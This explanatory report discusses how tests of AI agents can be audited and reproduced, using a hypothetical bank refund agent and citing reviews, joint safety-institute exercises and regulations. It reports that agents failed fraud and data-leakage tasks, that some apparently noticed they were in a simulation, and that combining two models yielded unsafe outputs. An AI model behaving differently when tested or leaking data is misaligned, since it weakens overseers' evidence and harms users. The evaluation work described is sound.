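Two reviews from 2026 suggest that such complete records are rare. Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, examined 22 studies that attacked AI agents. Their September review lists which of four kinds of material each study made public:

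| Material | Studies that shared it |
|---|---|
| Attack prompts or similar | 22 |
| Code | 20 |
| Datasets or test cases | 15 |
| Evaluation scripts or configurations | 8 |

None of the 22 studies shared all four. Sharing across the field is probably worse, because Baek and colleagues included only studies that had shared something. They also didn't check whether the shared code still runs. Testers shared scripts and configurations least often, but a second team needs these to score an attack in the same way, since "attack success" can mean that the agent wrote something forbidden, chose a malicious tool or changed an outside system.

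The other review, *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), covers published AI results in general. It collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks and checked whether each came with the few settings needed for a minimal attempt to repeat it, such as temperature and maximum answer length. At least one of these settings was missing in 96.5 percent of cases. For tests of agents, the evaluation plan and the evaluation limits were missing every time.

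Developers reported fewer of the basic settings than independent testers did. Where both had published results for the same model and benchmark, the developers' entries included an average of 0 percent of these settings, compared with 16.6 percent for the independent testers. These figures cover only what a reader can easily find, because some of the information may be in papers or appendices that never reached the database.

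Independent checks were also scarce. For 98.2 percent of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Several organisations had measured the same thing in 181 groups of results, and in 94 of those groups the results differed by more than 5 percent. Reuel and colleagues didn't allow for sampling error when they applied this threshold, so some of the disagreements may be due to chance. But without the settings, a reader usually can't tell chance from a real difference in method.

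### How can anyone check a secret test?

A trusted third party can check that a secret test has not changed without publishing it. Suppose an association of banks writes 1,000 secret refund cases and hires an auditor that sells no agents. Before the first test, the association publishes a hash of the files, a short code calculated from their contents. If anyone changes a single character, the code no longer matches, so the auditor can later confirm that every supplier took the same test.

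The auditor then draws 100 cases at random and checks the listed correct decisions, the disturbances and the grading. If it finds no errors, up to about 3 percent of the 1,000 cases could still contain errors. The auditor also runs deliberately bad agents through the test, such as one that pays twice after every crash and one that refuses every refund. If any of them gets a good score, the test isn't fit for use.

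The auditor can protect both sides by running the supplier's agent in a closed environment, where the supplier never sees the cases and the association never receives the agent. This is difficult if the agent uses a rented model, because the model's provider would have to promise not to keep the cases, and the auditor may have no way to check that it doesn't.

The association could also retire 200 cases a year and publish them with every agent's graded answers. Outsiders could then check past grading for mistakes, and developers would get new cases to practise on. The association would have to replace the retired cases with 200 new secret ones each year.

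Outsiders still have to trust the auditor's report, and an auditor paid by the suppliers has a reason to be lenient. It is safer for the association to pay the auditor and to have a second auditor repeat a small part of the work without seeing the first one's results.

The bank also benefits from keeping some things secret internally, as it does when it hides certain types of disturbance from its engineers. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises testers to use separate sets of cases for early experiments, tuning and the final score, and not to look at the final set while tuning. It counts breaking this rule among the most common and consequential mistakes in the field.

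### Comparing laboratories

Even with a complete record, two laboratories may get different results. ISO 5725, an international standard on the accuracy of measurements, sets out how to find the size of the difference. An organiser sends identical samples and the same written method to several laboratories, and each of them measures the samples several times with its own staff and equipment. The organiser then separates the variation within laboratories from the variation between them:

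reproducibility variance = within-laboratory variance + between-laboratory variance

Here reproducibility has its meaning from the science of measurement, not ACM's.

In a hypothetical example, five laboratories each install the bank's simulator and run the same 400 cases twice. Their average success rates are 0.80, 0.82, 0.78, 0.81 and 0.74. Within each laboratory, the success rate varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.02 (a variance of 0.0004).

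The variance of the five averages is 0.0010. Chance within laboratories accounts for 0.0004 ÷ 2 = 0.0002 of this, because each average comes from two runs. The remaining 0.0008 is the between-laboratory variance. The reproducibility variance for a single run is 0.0004 + 0.0008 = 0.0012, so the reproducibility standard deviation is 0.035.

The standard multiplies each standard deviation by 2.8 to get a limit that the difference between two single results should exceed only about 5 percent of the time. The limit is 2.8 × 0.02 = 0.056 for two results from the same laboratory and 2.8 × 0.035 = 0.098 for results from different laboratories. If one supplier's laboratory reports 0.86 and another's reports 0.80, the difference of 0.06 is within the limit for different laboratories, so the bank can't conclude that the first agent is better. It might have concluded that if it had considered only the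 variation within each laboratory, because 0.06 exceeds the same-laboratory limit.

The organiser should also find out why the fifth laboratory got 0.74. Perhaps its test harness stops slow cases too early. If so, the written method needs a rule about time limits, and the next comparison should show a smaller difference. Dropping the low result without finding a cause would make the test look more reproducible than it is.

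At $20 a case, this comparison would cost $80,000, which is more than the bank's testing budget. Even then, five laboratories would give only a rough estimate of the between-laboratory variance. Sharing the cost across an industry makes more sense. The laboratories should also run their tests in the same week or use an open-weight model, because ISO 5725 assumes identical samples and a rented model may change between tests.

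### What the joint testing exercises found

Government institutes have come closest to such comparisons. The Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes the first joint exercise, led by the American, British and Singaporean institutes, as a proof of concept. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) summarises the second, in which the network's members tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Seah and colleagues report the third, which tested agents.

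The fraud and leakage half of that exercise had 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Both agents often failed to behave safely. Averaged over the languages, one passed about 46 percent of the tasks and the other about 23 percent. But the testers ran each combination of agent and language only once, and they note that a difference of two percentage points is about three tasks. They present the exercise as a study of testing methods, not a ranking of models.

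Its most useful finding for other testers is that two judge models often disagreed with human graders about the same records. Depending on the language, one judge disagreed with the humans on 15 to 36 percent of the tasks and the other on 23 to 41 percent. The judges were usually more lenient, for example when an agent started on a harmful request and then paused to ask a question. In Mandarin Chinese, however, both were stricter than the humans, so a correction worked out in one language could make the scores less accurate in another.

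The human graders didn't always agree either. Some saw harm where others saw none, and some were quicker to mark a case as impossible to judge. Two laboratories that exclude different numbers of such cases can report different pass rates for identical behaviour. Before the bank sends its test to a second laboratory, the two should agree on how to grade doubtful cases.

A few agents also appeared to realise that they were in a simulation. In the English tests, the testers noticed this at least twice with one agent and five times with the other. They attribute much of it to the tools' design. Making the tools consistent may therefore have reduced realism more than the GitHub example alone suggests.

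The British and Australian institutes and the EU's AI Office ran the cybersecurity half of the exercise, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) and the full report. They ran a common baseline to align their setups, and then each varied different settings. Uncertainty about the success rate fell over the first five attempts at each task, but fell little over the next five. This is consistent with the rule that repeating tasks more often can't replace adding more tasks.

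Dividing the settings among the institutes let them test more settings for the same money. But ISO 5725 recommends that every laboratory run the same test several times, which is necessary to measure the difference between laboratories. The exercise is therefore good evidence about how tests of agents go wrong, but much weaker evidence about how much two competent laboratories would disagree.

The Singapore AISI's *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks* describes a follow-up in which the institutes tried to make the tasks, tools and environments more realistic, partly because human and automated graders had disagreed.

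### What the rules ask for

Existing rules require some of this work but give little statistical guidance. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires most financial firms to test the systems behind their critical or important functions at least once a year. Firms that regulators select must also undergo threat-led penetration testing, normally every three years, in which testers imitate real attackers on live systems. These requirements fit the layered design of frequent, inexpensive tests and a rare live one well. However, DORA doesn't specify how many times to repeat a test when the system gives varying answers.

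UK financial regulators gave banks until March 2025 to show that they could keep important services within their impact tolerances during severe but plausible disruptions. Banks must test this against scenarios they choose themselves, so a bank could meet the requirement without testing for silent degradation.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to a legal requirement for AI resilience. It requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and to resist attempts to manipulate them. It mentions backup plans as one way to achieve this, and requires developers to guard against harmful feedback in systems that keep learning. But it sets no minimum score and leaves how to measure resilience to later work. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until as late as December 2027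 for uses such as credit scoring, so suppliers need to check which date now applies to their product. The bank's agent probably falls outside Article 15, because the Act's high-risk list covers AI that assesses people's creditworthiness but not AI that handles refunds.

The company that supplies the underlying model may face different expectations. According to the International Network's guidance, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity (whether the results hold outside the test) and reproducibility. This is close to requiring both realism and repeatability. The code is voluntary and covers the model, not the bank's agent.

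The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) is guidance for government test teams, not law. It states that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because their outputs are unpredictable and can change with small changes in the input. It recommends involving testers early in development and supplementing physical tests with mathematical proofs. The first edition leaves the problems specific to generative AI systems, such as the refund agent, to later releases.

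There may be even less outside finance and defence. In *Load-Bearing*, a December 2026 paper on AI in American power grids, transport and other critical infrastructure, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky write that few guardrails have emerged to ensure that people understand and manage AI's most acute risks.

### Do agents break the assumptions behind testing?

The layered design assumes that a well-run test can reveal something about an agent in use. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, August 2026) gives the strongest reason to doubt this. It reviews 240 documented testing practices, identifies eight assumptions behind them, and argues that AI agents weaken all eight.

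| Assumption | What it means for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Bounded behaviour | Testers can sort what the agent might do into classes and sample each class |
| Specifiable inputs | Testers know beforehand what kinds of information it will read |
| Fixed connections | It uses only the tools and systems it had during the test |
| Repeatable behaviour | Repeated trials are independent results of one stable process |
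| Current evidence | A pass remains valid until someone announces a change |
| Stable objective | It pursues the same goal from start to finish |
| Composability | Tests of the parts are a reliable guide to the whole |
| Supervisability | A person can follow what it does and intervene in time |

On this view, the bank could have accurate test results and a clear safety claim and still draw the wrong conclusion, because the results would not be enough to support the claim. The agent that serves customers in June may have different memories, tools and habits from the one the bank tested in March.

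The assumption of repeatable behaviour affects the bank's budget. Suppose the 1,500 simulated trials consist of 30 outages with 50 refunds in each, and the results of any two refunds in the same outage have a correlation of 0.1. The variance is then 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9 times as large as it would be with independent trials, and the standard error rises from 0.010 to 0.025. Richard and colleagues point out that replaying a recorded run shows that the recorded configuration is reproducible, not that the system in use is. The replays' standard error of 0.003 therefore applies only to the recorded runs.

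Richard and colleagues cite an experiment that provides evidence against composability, the idea that test results for separate components still hold when the components are combined. An attacker who combined two AI models got unsafe results 43 percent of the time, although each model complied with harmful requests less than 3 percent of the time when attacked alone. A bank that tested its language model and its fraud filter separately could similarly miss a failure that appears only when they work together.

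Richard and colleagues conclude that the public record doesn't support broad claims about how a whole system behaves, but that narrower claims could be supported if the methods mature. "The agent is resilient" is too broad, but the bank might be able to defend a narrower claim: "With its March memory, these four tools and a limit of $200 per refund, the agent stops paying within one minute in at least 95 percent of simulated ledger outages of 5 to 20 minutes." The bank can also enforce some limits outside the agent. For example, the payment tool could reject a second payment for the same claim, whatever the agent plans to do.

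The eight assumptions can also fail partially, and testers can often measure the effect. The refunds that share an outage make the standard error two and a half times as large, but the result is still meaningful. The bank can make the assumption of fixed connections hold again by blocking new tools until it has tested them. It can test the composability assumption by comparing the parts' results with the whole agent's.

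The criticism also has limits. Richard and colleagues mostly inferred the weaknesses from the properties of agents and did not test them in practice. They relied on public documents, which may leave out what military testers do in secret. They also had military command in mind, where an enemy manipulates the information and several agents may share the work, which is a much harder case than a refund agent with four tools and a payment limit.

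Even for the bank, it is harder to defend claims that the evidence is current and that the agent can be supervised. An agent with lasting memory can change while its version number stays the same, so nothing prompts a retest. One approach Richard and colleagues describe is to keep a frozen copy of the agent as it was when it passed, and regularly give it a sample of the live agent's cases. If the two start making different decisions, the live agent has drifted from the behavior that was tested. Approval would then have an expiry condition, and a named person would be responsible for acting on it. How much drift should trigger a new test is still unresolved. Richard and colleagues left methods for measuring supervisability out of their assessment, but they argue that keeping a person nominally in charge isn't evidence that the person could stop the agent in time.
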